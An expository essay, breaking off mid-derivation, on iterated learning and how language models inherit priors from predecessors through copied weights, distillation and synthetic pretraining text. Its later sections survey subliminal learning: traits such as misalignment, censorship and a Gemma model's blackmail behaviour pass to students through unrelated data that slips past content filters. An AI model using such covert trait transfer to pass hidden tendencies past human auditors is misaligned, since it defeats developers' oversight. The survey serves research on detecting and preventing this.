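# When a Language Model's Prior Is Partly Inherited from Its Predecessor

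## Why a chain of learners with a fixed prior forgets where it began

In iterated learning, each learner learns from the output of an earlier learner who learned in the same way. Children acquire a language from adults who acquired it as children, and stories, songs and social customs pass down the generations similarly. Linguists began simulating the process on computers in the late 1990s to find out how much of the structure of human language could come from repeated learning alone. The theory now also applies to successive language models, which form a chain of learners because developers train them partly on text that earlier models wrote and often build a new model directly out of an old one.

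Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved the best-known result about these chains in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*. Under certain conditions, what the first learner learned is eventually lost, and where the chain ends up depends only on the learners' prior, which is what a learner favours before it sees the training data for its stage. One of the conditions is that all the learners share one fixed prior. A model built from its predecessor may well violate that condition, since part of its prior came from the predecessor. How much this matters is hard to judge without first seeing how the result works when the condition holds.

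### Teachers, pupils and priors

Suppose a teacher speaks a language that a pupil has never heard. The pupil hears a limited number of the teacher's sentences, works out a grammar that could have produced them, and later utters new sentences from which the next pupil learns. Pupils never see their teacher's grammar, so the sentences are the only transmitted content.

In *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, Kirby (2017) calls the limited sample a bottleneck. A grammar persists only if a learner can reconstruct it from a fraction of the sentences it allows. In the early simulations that Kirby surveys, chains began with random pairings of signals and meanings and ended with compositional languages, in which the meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts. Up to a point, a tighter bottleneck sped up this change. But each simulation used its own learning program,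 and it was unclear how much of the final language the programmers had unintentionally built into the learner.

A Bayesian model of learning makes the learner's leanings explicit. The learner considers a set of hypotheses, here possible grammars, and gives each a probability P(h) before seeing any data. This is the prior. The likelihood, P(d | h), is the probability of the data if the hypothesis were true. Multiplying the two for every hypothesis, and rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the posterior, which is what the learner believes after combining its prior with the data:

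P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)

*Model 16*, a chapter of an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, illustrates the rule with a headache. The sufferer considers three possible causes, with prior probabilities of 0.5 for indigestion, 0.4 for dehydration and 0.1 for a brain tumour. The probability of a headache is 0.1 given indigestion, 0.9 given dehydration and 0.8 given a tumour. The posterior probabilities are about 0.73 for dehydration, 0.16 for a tumour and 0.10 for indigestion, so indigestion goes from the most probable cause to the least probable.

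A Markov chain is a sequence of states in which the next state depends only on the present one, as in a board game where the next square depends on the current square and a roll of the dice. Iterated learning is a Markov chain because a pupil's grammar depends on the teacher's grammar, through the teacher's sentences, and on nothing earlier. Many Markov chains have a stationary distribution, a set of long-run probabilities for the states that does not depend on where the chain began.

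### The convergence theorem

In Griffiths and Kalish's model, each learner sees data from the previous learner and samples a hypothesis, such as a grammar, from its posterior. If a grammar has posterior probability 0.7, the learner adopts it 70% of the time. The learner then uses the grammar it adopted to produce data for the next learner.

The proof that the prior is stationary takes only a few lines. Suppose that at some generation the teacher's hypothesis follows the prior. The probability that the pupil sees data d is then P(d | h) P(h) added up over all hypotheses, and this sum is exactly the P(d) in the denominator of Bayes' rule. The pupil adopts hypothesis h′ with probability P(d | h′) P(h′) / P(d). Averaging over the data the pupil might see, P(d) cancels:

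Σ_d P(h′ | d) P(d) = Σ_d P(d | h′) P(h′) = P(h′)

The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible data under one hypothesis add up to one. So if the teacher's hypothesis is distributed according to the prior, the pupil's is too, and so is every later learner's.

A chain of learners converges to its stationary distribution wherever it starts, by the general theory of Markov chains, provided the chain is ergodic. This roughly means that it can get from any state to any other and does not cycle through states with a fixed period. Griffiths and Kalish also point out that iterated learning is an instance of the Gibbs sampler, an algorithm statisticians use to draw from the joint distribution of two quantities when a direct draw is difficult. They draw one quantity given the other, then the other given the new value of the first, and so on. A chain of learners alternates in the same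 way between a hypothesis given data and data given a hypothesis. Existing results on the Gibbs sampler therefore apply, including the result that the distance to the stationary distribution falls geometrically with the number of generations.

The comparison also makes the result less surprising. After the first generation, no new evidence about the world enters the chain. Each learner sees only data sampled from the previous learner's beliefs, and each applies the same prior again.

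Griffiths and Kalish work through a case with two languages, each consisting of the single word "Gavagai", which speakers utter at the sight of some objects and not others. Suppose the languages agree on half of all objects, speakers err one time in twenty, each learner observes one speaker's response to one object, and the prior gives language 1 a probability of 0.6. A response to an object on which the languages agree leaves that probability at 0.6. A response that fits only language 1 raises it to 0.97, and one that fits only language 2 lowers it to 0.07. Overall, a learner taught by a language-2 speaker acquires language 1 with probability 0.36, and a learner taught by a language-1 speaker acquires language 2 with probability 0.24. When the probability of language 1 is 0.6, switches in the two directions are equally likely, since 0.6 × 0.24 equals 0.4 × 0.36. From any other starting probability,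 the gap to 0.6 shrinks to about 40% of its size each generation. If the first speaker uses language 2, the probability that the learner speaks language 1 is 0.36 after one generation, 0.50 after two and 0.56 after three.

For learners who sample, widening the bottleneck by giving each learner more data slows the chain's changes but doesn't alter its long-run behavior. Griffiths and Kalish simulated a larger case with 260 possible languages, four of them compositional and the rest arbitrary, and let each learner see between one and ten utterances. With more utterances, the chains stayed in the same language for longer, but the share of time they spent in each language still matched the prior. Compositional languages were common when the prior gave them a combined probability of 0.5 and rare when it gave them 0.01.

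### What the theorem assumes

The theorem rests on five assumptions:

1. All learners have the same hypotheses, the same prior over them, and the same way of learning and of producing data. None of this changes over time.
2. Data are the only channel. Each learner learns from data that its predecessor produced, and receives nothing else from it.
3. Learners use correct likelihoods: the probabilities they apply when interpreting data are those with which their teachers really produce it.
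4. Learners sample a hypothesis from the posterior.
5. The chain is ergodic.

Some of the conditions for convergence can be relaxed. Griffiths and Kalish show that a very large population, in which each learner learns from a random member of the population a moment earlier, settles at the same distribution as a single chain of learners. Ergodicity fails mainly when there are several hypotheses that a chain can enter but never leave. In the example with two languages, this happens only if the languages disagree about every object and speakers never err, so a little noise is enough to restore convergence.

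The assumption of a shared prior is stricter, since chains with mixed or changing priors need not settle at any one learner's prior. The shared prior need not be innate. Griffiths and Kalish treat it as a summary of everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to acquire, including memory limits, the general character of the learning algorithm, and earlier experience with other data. *Model 16* goes further and allows that learners might acquire their priors culturally. The theorem holds wherever the prior came from, as long as every generation has the same one.

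Suppose learners pick the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability instead of sampling from the posterior. With the two languages above, a chain of such learners speaks language 1 about 95% of the time in the long run, although the prior gives it only 0.6. The figure would be the same if the prior gave it 0.51 or 0.94, because a learner who has seen uninformative data always picks the language with the higher prior, however small the difference. The figure depends instead on the amount of noise and the overlap between the languages.

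When learners pick the most probable hypothesis, the bottleneck matters again. In the simulation with 260 languages and a prior of 0.5 on the compositional ones, these learners spoke only compositional languages when each saw one or two utterances, and arbitrary languages appeared only from three utterances upwards. This may reconcile the theorem with the earlier simulations, since Griffiths and Kalish note that many of the learning programs in them amount to picking the most probable hypothesis. They add that gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks, can be read the same way. In general, they expect such chains to stay near the peak of the prior. This is a looser claim than the result for sampling, but the prior still dominates the chain.

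### A test with human learners

People aren't guaranteed to learn like Bayesian agents, so whether a chain of them ends up at their prior has to be tested. The two theorists and a third psychologist did so in the same year with 288 undergraduates at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette. They had the students learn how one quantity depends on another, because earlier research had shown that people doing this tend to expect a straight line with a positive slope.

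Each participant saw a horizontal bar on a screen and adjusted a vertical bar to the height they thought went with it. In 50 training trials, the computer then showed the correct height. In 50 test trials, half of them with new bar widths, it gave no feedback. The answers from the test trials became the training data for the next participant, though participants did not know this and never met. There were 32 chains, or "families", of nine participants each. The first participant in each chain trained on one of four relationships between width and height: a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve, or random pairings. Each relationship was used to start eight chains.

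After nine generations, 28 of the 32 chains had reached the rising line, usually within a few generations. Eight of those 28 had started there, so 20 of the 24 chains that started elsewhere reached it. Three chains ended on the falling line, two of which had started there, and one had not settled.

These results are good evidence that the starting data lose their influence and that what replaces them resembles an independently measured bias. They are weaker evidence for the exact theorem, because nine generations and 32 chains are too few to establish that the chains had reached their stationary distribution, let alone to compare its details with a prior. The falling lines could reflect a small amount of prior probability on that relationship, as the experimenters suggest, or those chains may not have had enough time to move away from it.

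### How fast the chain forgets

For anyone interested in a particular trait, the speed of forgetting matters at least as much as the final state. The standard model of this forgetting is simple enough to solve by hand. Reali and Griffiths (2009) applied it to word learning in *The evolution of frequency distributions*.

Let the trait be a proportion, such as how often a speaker uses one of two competing words. Each learner sees n observations from its predecessor and estimates the proportion behind them. Its prior is a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1, with mean m and strength s. The strength is how many observations the prior is worth: it acts like s imaginary observations, of which a share m showed the trait. A learner who sees the trait in x of n real observations has a posterior with mean

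(sm + x) / (s + n)

If the predecessor's trait is θ, then x is nθ on average. Putting this in and subtracting m gives

expected next trait − m = [n / (n + s)] × (θ − m)

So the expected distance from the prior mean shrinks by the factor n/(n + s) in every generation. Take a prior mean of 0.1, a first generation with a trait of 0.9, a prior worth 10 observations, and 90 observations per generation. The factor is 0.9. The expected trait falls to 0.82 after one generation and to about 0.38 after ten, and its distance from 0.1 halves every 6.6 generations. Changing only the number of observations has a large effect on these figures:

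| Observations per generation (n) | Factor per generation | Half-life in generations | Expected trait after 10 generations | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 6.6 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| 990 | 0.99 | 69 | 0.82 | 0.58 |

All three chains end up in the same place, but an observer who followed the bottom row for ten generations might reasonably conclude that the trait was permanent. A persistent trait is therefore not enough to refute the theorem. To tell whether the trait is permanent, one has to know the ratio of data to prior strength or watch the chain for long enough.

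These are averages over many chains, and a single chain keeps fluctuating. When learners sample, the stationary distribution in the worked example is the prior, and about 4% of it lies above 0.3. So roughly one late generation in 25 will show the trait at more than three times the prior mean by chance alone.

In the worked example, the two kinds of learner also lead to different results. The prior has a mean of 0.1 but is highest at zero. A learner who picks the peak of the posterior estimates the trait as x/98, so once a generation produces no instance of the trait, no later generation can recover it. After ten generations the average is again about 0.38, nearly the same as for learners who sample from the posterior. In the long run, the trait disappears from the chain of learners who pick the peak but persists at an average of 0.1 among learners who sample.

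Reali and Griffiths fitted the model to chains of people. Each task had ten chains of five generations, and each learner saw ten observations of each item. In one task, participants learned two competing names for each of several novel objects. Thirty people who did this outside a chain used the names in roughly the proportions they had heard, and only six of them used a single name for each object. In the chains, every participant did so by the fourth generation. In the other task, participants watched ten coin flips and then predicted ten more. The chains began with nine of the ten flips landing the same way, and nine of the ten chains moved towards an even split.

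Both fitted priors have a mean of one half, but the prior for names is equivalent to about 0.05 observations and the prior for coins to about 8.8. By the formula above, the half-life is around 130 generations for names and 1.1 for coins. Each chain of names therefore settled on one name very quickly, but which name it settled on still depended heavily on the starting proportions.

### The prior as a source of mutation

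Population geneticists call what happened to the names genetic drift, which is random change in the frequency of variants from one generation to the next. It arises because each generation is a finite sample of the one before. Blythe (2011) explains in *Neutral Evolution* that when copying is the only process at work, every variant except one eventually dies out. Mutation prevents this by continually reintroducing lost variants.

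In iterated learning, the prior does the work of mutation. The estimate (sm + x)/(s + n) from the previous section can also take the form

(1 − u) × (x/n) + u × m, where u = s / (n + s)

Each observation that a learner produces is therefore either a copy of a randomly chosen observation from its training data, with probability 1 − u, or a mutation, with probability u. A mutation shows the trait with probability m, whatever the training data contained. In the worked example, the mutation rate u is 10/100, or 0.1. Reali and Griffiths proved that this chain is equivalent to the Wright–Fisher model, the textbook model of genetic drift with mutation. Their proof applies to learners who adopt the mean of the posterior (they class these as maximisers, though the mean and the peak generally differ). Learners who instead sample from the posterior add more randomness, but the average pull towards m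 is the same. Blythe cautions that the exact match depends on these choices of prior, likelihood and estimate, and on each learner getting all its data in one batch from one teacher.

If the prior strength is zero, the mutation rate is zero too. Chains that start with a trait of 0.9 then keep an average of 0.9 forever, with nine in ten ending at 1 and the rest at 0. Finite samples change the trait in individual chains but not the average across them, so all of the forgetting comes from the prior.

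This account leaves out selection, the other main force in evolution. In *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013) identify its cultural counterpart as the choice of whom to learn from. A chain with one teacher per pupil offers no such choice, so it isolates the effect of learning biases. They ran 30 chains of 13 people, each of whom learned an invented set of colour words from examples labelled by the person before. The chains that started from random divisions of the colour space moved towards systems like those of 110 languages from non-industrial societies, so learning biases were enough to cause this shift without selection.

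In all of these models, the chain cannot move the point at which mutations arrive. The prior mean m is the same for every learner, so each generation pulls the trait back towards the same place, however far it has strayed. What happens if m itself comes from the predecessor?

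## What a language model's prior is, and how a predecessor gets into it

In the standard model, a theorist specifies the learners' prior. For a language model, we have to infer the prior from how developers build the model, and the answer depends on which part of that process we count as learning from data.

### Each stage of training has its own prior

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, a network with random initial weights learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in trillions of tokens of text. Mid-training continues this on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text. The result is the base model, which developers then fine-tune into an assistant using example answers and rewards. Users' prompts later affect the model's answers but don't change its weights.

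Since a prior is always prior to some particular data, it changes with the stage:

| Stage | Prior | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Architecture, optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) and random initial weights | Pretraining text |
| Fine-tuning | Base model | Example answers and rewards |
| Conversation | Finished model | The prompt |

The data of one stage become part of the prior for the next. The learner from the previous section has a prior with a mean of 0.1, worth 10 observations. If it first sees 90 observations, 81 of which show the trait, its posterior mean is 82/100, or 0.82. This posterior is the prior for the next stage, where it is worth 100 observations. If 10 of the 100 observations in that stage show the trait, the learner ends with a mean of 92/200, or 0.46. A learner starting from the original prior and seeing only the later observations would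 end at 11/110, or 0.10.

An exact Bayesian would also reach 0.46 by taking in all 190 observations at once, so for a single learner it makes no difference which observations count as part of the prior and which as later data. It does matter in a chain of learners, because the convergence theorem requires every generation to have the same prior. If all generations read the same human text in the first stage, that text can count as part of the prior, and the theorem still applies to the later stage. But if the predecessor wrote some of the text, each generation starts the later stage with a different prior.

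Neural networks only approximate Bayesian learners, but the comparison between initial weights and a prior is fairly close. In linear regression with more weights than data points, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent ends at the one closest to where it started. As the noise in the data goes to zero, a Bayesian whose prior is a bell curve centred on those starting weights would choose the same setting. This is only an analogy for large networks, but it suggests why a model that starts from its predecessor's weights should tend to stay near them wherever the new data allow it.

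### Eliciting the prior of a finished model

The convergence theorem also makes it possible to measure a prior by running a chain of identical learners and recording where it settles. Psychologists had used this method with people for years before Zhu and Griffiths (2024) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. In one task, they gave GPT-4 the current age of a random man and asked it to predict how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, put it into the next prompt, and repeated the process. The weights stayed fixed, so every "generation" was the same learner. Each task had 100 chains of 12 steps.

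Another task concerned how strongly a protein promotes or blocks the expression of a gene. The chains started from four different combinations of causal strengths and settled within seven or eight steps on distributions that looked much like those from earlier experiments with people. Zhu and Griffiths then gave GPT-4 new causal problems and used Bayesian models to predict its answers. With the elicited prior, the predictions correlated with GPT-4's answers at 0.86 for promoting causes and 0.79 for blocking ones. A uniform prior, which treats all strengths as equally likely, gave 0.85 and 0.72. For blocking causes, the uniform prior had a slightly lower average error. The elicited prior therefore captures something about GPT-4, but in this test it captured little more than a uniform prior did.

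The results for coins are harder to interpret. GPT-4 saw the outcome of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in another 100, and the chains drifted towards coins that nearly always land heads or nearly always land tails. It would be strange for GPT-4 to believe that most coins are like this. Zhu and Griffiths compare the drift with how people learn two competing names for an object. But when Reali and Griffiths ran chains of people on a task about coins, the chains mostly moved towards an even split.

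Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer another explanation. The model may simply repeat the proportion it saw instead of sampling from a posterior, so that after seven heads in ten flips it gives 70 in 100. This is the chain with zero prior strength from the previous section, so it ends at all heads or all tails, with odds that depend on where it started. An experimenter who started chains evenly on both sides would see a symmetrical, two-peaked distribution and might mistake it for a prior. Cui and Yu call this a "false prior".

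They propose varying the starting value. A chain of samplers should reach the same final distribution from any start, unlike a chain of copiers. On coins, GPT-4o-mini's final distribution depended on the start almost exactly as copying predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B each ended in its own distribution whatever the start, with both Claude models centred near one half. GPT-4o always ended at all heads, apparently because it avoided predicting zero heads and so could never get stuck there. On life expectancy, every model passed the test.

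The test can mislead in both directions. GPT-4o passed it on coins without having a believable prior about them. A learner that does sample can fail if the chain is short and the learner's prior is as weak as people's prior for names. So if the result depends on the start, the chain has not revealed a prior, but the model is not necessarily copying.

Even a successful elicitation recovers the prior for conversation, which already mixes the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. Running the same chains on two consecutive models could show whether their priors differ, but not how much of the later model's prior came from the earlier one. Finding that out requires looking at how developers make the later model.

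### Starting from the predecessor's weights

The most direct way to inherit a prior is to copy the weights. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, did this repeatedly in 2025. According to the DeepSeek-V3.1 model card, the company built that model's base by training the V3 base model on another 839 billion tokens, mainly to handle longer documents. It had trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the new text was less than 6% of the old. Later that year it started V3.2-Exp from a base version of an updated V3.1 and trained it on about 945 billion more tokens. At the level of base models, these releases form a carry-over chain, in which every generation starts from its predecessor's weights.

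Copying a predecessor's weights into its successor transfers everything the weights encode, including tendencies that nobody has measured. The successor keeps all of this except what later training overwrites. It never has random weights, so the inherited weights affect its prior at every stage of training.

But what the weights pass on depends on which version of the predecessor the developer copies. DeepSeek went back to base models, so the weights did not include anything fine-tuning had added to the V3 assistant. A developer who starts from the finished assistant also passes on the results of fine-tuning. If several assistants all start from the same unchanged base model, none of them inherits anything from another through the weights. Those assistants form a restart chain, and the standard theorem may hold for them as long as none is trained on data that came from another.

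Pruning copies only part of the weights. The developer removes the components that contribute least to the network's output, then retrains what remains. For Nemotron Nano 2, also in 2025, NVIDIA trained a base model with 12 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, fine-tuned it, and pruned it to 9 billion. Pruning damages the network and could erase some traits. But NVIDIA repaired the damage by training the smaller model to reproduce the larger one's outputs, so what the smaller model relearned came from the same predecessor.

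### Learning from the predecessor's outputs

That repair step is an example of distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. There are two common forms. In one, the student matches the teacher's whole list of probabilities for the next token. If p_T is the teacher's distribution and p_θ that of a student with weights θ, the loss at each position is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

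KL(p_T ‖ p_θ) = Σ_y p_T(y) log [p_T(y) / p_θ(y)]

In the other form, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on them as ordinary text. The loss is −log p_θ(y), averaged over answers y that the teacher sampled. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, use the fact that this average splits into two parts:

average of −log p_θ(y) = H(p_T) + KL(p_T ‖ p_θ)

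H(p_T) is the entropy of the teacher's distribution, which measures how varied its answers are, and the student cannot change it. Both forms of distillation therefore train the student toward the same distribution if data is unlimited. When data is limited, sampled answers carry less information than the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 60%, matching provides that number directly, whereas estimating it to within about five percentage points takes about 100 samples.

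Developers use both methods. Google trained all its 2025 Gemma 3 models by distillation, using the teacher's probabilities for 256 candidates sampled from a far larger vocabulary for each token. DeepSeek fine-tuned several open models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 800,000 sampled answers, most of them generated by its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Alibaba's Qwen team used both methods for the smaller Qwen3 models, training them first on answers from larger models and then to match those models' output probabilities.

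Distillation copies the teacher's behaviour on the chosen prompts, and on other prompts only where the student happens to generalise in the same way. During distillation, the teacher's answers are data and the student's prior is its own, but at the next stage those answers are part of the prior. Google distilled during pretraining, so the teacher influenced the base model and everything built from it. DeepSeek distilled after pretraining, so the Qwen and Llama base models were unchanged.

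The student may also inherit something other than what the teacher had. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 preferences, such as a favourite colour, and trained students on unrelated output, mostly numbers. They then measured how much more probable each of the 30 answers had become. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own. For instance, a teacher whose favourite colour was emerald raised the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of answering "emerald". The pattern appeared both with sampled answers and with matched probabilities. These gains are relative to the untrained student, so they do not mean that the student ends up preferring green overall. Still, an audit that looks only for the teacher's exact trait can miss much of what the student inherited.

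### Reading the predecessor's text in pretraining

A successor can also start from random weights and be influenced by its predecessor only through its training data. Alibaba pretrained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. According to its 2025 technical report, the company produced part of this data with models of the previous generation, Qwen2.5, using them to extract and clean up text from scanned documents and to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code.

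Putting a predecessor's text in the pretraining data changes the prior for fine-tuning but not the prior for pretraining. The new model inherits only what the predecessor wrote down, such as facts, explanations, style and occasional opinions, and human text in the data dilutes this inheritance. A predecessor that only cleans up scanned documents may pass on little of its own character, but it could pass on far more if it writes textbooks from scratch.

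Some traits appear in base models before any fine-tuning. In *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, Conmy (2026) reports that the base model of Qwen3.5-9B calls itself Qwen much more often than other base models call themselves by their own names, and suspects mid-training as the cause. The same base model also showed much of the political censorship found in Qwen assistants. Text from earlier Qwen models could explain both traits, but so could other text that the developer chose. The censorship might also come from human-written Chinese web pages.

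A predecessor can shape this reading without writing any of it. Developers use existing models to filter pretraining text, label which of two answers is better and grade outputs. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) show that selecting training data can pass on a preference. They start from a dataset of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They give a model an instruction, such as to love owls, and measure how far the instruction shifts the model's log-probabilities towards the preferred answer. A student model trained only on the pairs with the largest shifts picks up the instructed preference, although the instructed model wrote none of the answers.

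### Why shared initial weights matter

A student model can pick up a teacher's traits even from text that doesn't express them. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025, in a study later published in *Nature*. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. When asked about its favourite animal, the student chose owls far more often than before. They called this subliminal learning. It also worked when the teacher's trait came from fine-tuning instead of an instruction, when the training data was program code instead of numbers, and with traits as serious as broad misalignment. The teacher and student had to come from the same base model.

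Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that accounts for this condition. Let teacher and student both start from weights θ₀, and suppose that a small amount of training has moved the teacher to θ₀ + Δ. The student now learns to match the teacher's output on some input x. Because the two models were identical before, their outputs on x differ by approximately JΔ, where the matrix J records how strongly each output on x responds to each weight. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference changes the student's weights by

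Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ

where η is the step size. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, one multiplies the two changes together:

Δ · Δ_S = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves towards the teacher unless training made no difference to the teacher's output on x. This holds whatever x contains. If the teacher's change came from a gradient step that strengthened a trait, the student's step either strengthens the trait too or leaves it unchanged.

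The argument fails when the teacher and student start from different weights. The difference between their outputs then mostly reflects their different starting points, and the same change in weights affects each model's outputs differently. The derivation therefore no longer produces a square, and the student's step can go in any direction relative to the teacher's.

The theorem covers only a small step near the shared starting point, a limit that *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses. A teacher that has moved further gives a clearer signal at first, but nothing guarantees that the student will keep moving towards it over many steps. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this in a small network with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The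 teacher learned to recognise digits. The student began with the same initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Averaged over 100 runs, the student recognised 55% of digits, compared with 10% by chance.

The step that matched the noise outputs pointed slightly towards better digit recognition 78% of the time. The average cosine between the two directions was only 0.0075, so they were almost at right angles. The student nevertheless learned to recognise digits through this small overlap. When Kitkana and Arora removed it from each step, the student matched the extra outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%.

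*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the same kind of network and finds that the number of extra outputs limits how many independent features of the teacher's learning can pass through such a channel to the student. Sharing a starting point is also a matter of degree, at least in small networks, so the teacher's and student's initial weights need not match perfectly. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* varied the similarity of those weights continuously and found that the similarity of the two networks' internal representations after training correlated at 0.98 with how much the student had learned.

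Shared weights give the student the right likelihood, in the terms of the previous section. A preference for owls slightly changes which numbers this particular model writes, and a student with the same weights has the same mapping from preferences to numbers. The numbers are therefore evidence about owls to that student, though not to anyone else. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains the need for shared initial weights in much this way. Hu and colleagues show that the data does contain information about the preference. They searched for the instruction that would make a set of number sequences most probable for the original model, and in 18 of 20 attempts they recovered one that named the right animal. This sometimes worked even with data that had given the student no preference in ordinary fine-tuning.

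A shared base model therefore gives consecutive models similar priors and lets traits pass between them through seemingly unrelated data. This transfer matters wherever developers distil between related models. For V3.2-Exp, DeepSeek fine-tuned several specialist models from one base checkpoint and used their answers to train the final model, which started from the same checkpoint. DeepSeek also trained Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 answers, but the theorem doesn't apply there because those models started from different weights than their teacher.

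### Does the effect need low-rank fine-tuning?

Most experiments on subliminal learning with open models use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. It freezes each weight matrix W₀ and trains only a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) B A

B and A are narrow matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how many independent directions it can have. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. Developers of large models often use it, so if subliminal learning happened only with LoRA, it would matter much less for real successors.

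In June 2026 two groups reported that it did. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 10,000 number sequences. Transfer rose with LoRA rank, peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and then fell. Full fine-tuning produced none. The trait also depended on context. A student trained with Qwen's default system prompt (the standing instruction placed before a conversation) named wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, 13% with no system prompt, and 20% with a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT.

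In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues also saw no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models. They traced the effect to a steering vector, a fixed direction that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. Telling the teacher to love cats moves its activations in roughly one direction, and training the student on the teacher's numbers moves the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Undoing the student's shift along that direction removed more than half of the preference. When an animal's vector did not change the model's answers, the preference for that animal did not transfer. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that the vector does not fully explain the effect. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students of a teacher with a learned numerical skill got 11% of problems right in a range the teacher had never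 trained on, while a model steered with the best single vector got none right.

The newest evidence goes against the claim that LoRA is necessary. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) noticed that Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for all ranks, though low ranks need a much larger one. When they tuned the rate for each rank, the peak disappeared and the lowest rank transferred the trait best. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. But with 500,000 different sequences, students acquired a strong preference for cats at every rank and with full fine-tuning. At higher ranks, repetition was a poor substitute for more sequences, since 40 passes over 10,000 sequences had less effect than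 two passes over 25,800.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also supports this. With 100,000 number sequences and a different Qwen model, the average gain in the log-probability of the teacher's trait was 3.87 at rank 8 and 3.42 at rank 256. The earlier failures under full fine-tuning seem to have come from too little data, at least for simple preferences. Developers can easily generate half a million examples, so full fine-tuning alone does not protect against inheriting a trait. It is less clear whether the dependence on system prompts also weakens with more data.

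Feng and colleagues' results also complicate the analogy between initial weights and a prior. They penalised the student's weights for moving away from their starting values, which in Bayesian terms makes the prior stronger. In the simple model of the previous section, a stronger prior gives the data less influence. Here, the penalties made high-rank students acquire more of the teacher's trait. The same happened when training on preferences held the student closer to a reference model. Feng and colleagues suggest that loving cats is a simple change that accounts for all the numbers, whereas memorising each sequence takes many separate changes. A penalty on change favours the simple explanation. If they are right, a strong prior does not necessarily protect a student from its teacher's traits, and can help to pass on those that are simple for this kind of network to represent.

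### Transfer between different models

Traits pass through number sequences mainly between models with shared initial weights, so a developer could mostly prevent this transfer by changing to a new base model. Blank and colleagues found that steering vectors from one model made that model worse at predicting numbers written by another, which fits their view that the signal in such data is specific to the model. Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between base models.

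With richer data, effects can carry over between different kinds of model. Aden-Ali and colleagues' selection method works on ordinary text, and subsets chosen with one model produced the intended effect in models with different architectures. Conmy's experiments are closer to how developers distil models. The teachers answered 20,000 ordinary prompts from a public fine-tuning dataset, and the students came from other model families.

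One teacher was a Gemma model that tended to express despair when repeatedly told it was wrong. A Qwen base model trained on its answers showed a milder form of the same tendency. Conmy removed every answer in which a grader found any negative emotion, about 1,000 answers, and the tendency remained. Stricter filtering removed twice as many and barely weakened it. Removing all answers that mentioned Gemma or Google made no difference, so the student had not simply concluded that it was Gemma.

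In another experiment, a Qwen assistant taught a small Llama model. Conmy first removed every answer that a classifier flagged as sensitive, which was only 4 of 20,000. The Llama model denied about 1% of documented facts on politically sensitive Chinese topics before this training and about 35% after it. A third trait, blackmail, transferred less reliably. Training on answers from a Gemma model that blackmailed nearly every time in a standard test scenario raised an NVIDIA model's blackmail rate from 5% to 26%, but a Qwen base model trained on the same teacher's answers hardly ever blackmailed.

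The shared-weights theorem can't explain these cases. Feng and colleagues favour the explanation that supposedly clean answers still contain faint traces of meaning, which any capable model can pick up. Later work on Conmy's censorship experiment suggests that answers about politics in general may have carried that trait. If so, such traces would also pass from a predecessor's text into a successor with fresh initial weights, and filters for open expressions of a trait would miss many of them.

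## How an inherited prior changes the chain: a worked model

A predecessor can influence its successor through both the data the successor learns from and the prior it starts with. The convergence theorem allows only for influence through the data. Changing one line of the chain that Reali and Griffiths used for word frequencies is enough to show what the prior adds. This change is not in their paper, and the numbers that follow are calculations from the changed model that don't describe any real series of language models.

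### Adding the predecessor to the prior

As before, the trait is a proportion θ, each learner sees n observations from its predecessor, and x of these show the trait. The prior is worth s observations. In the standard chain its mean is always m. Let the successor's prior mean instead be

μ = (1 − w) m + w θ

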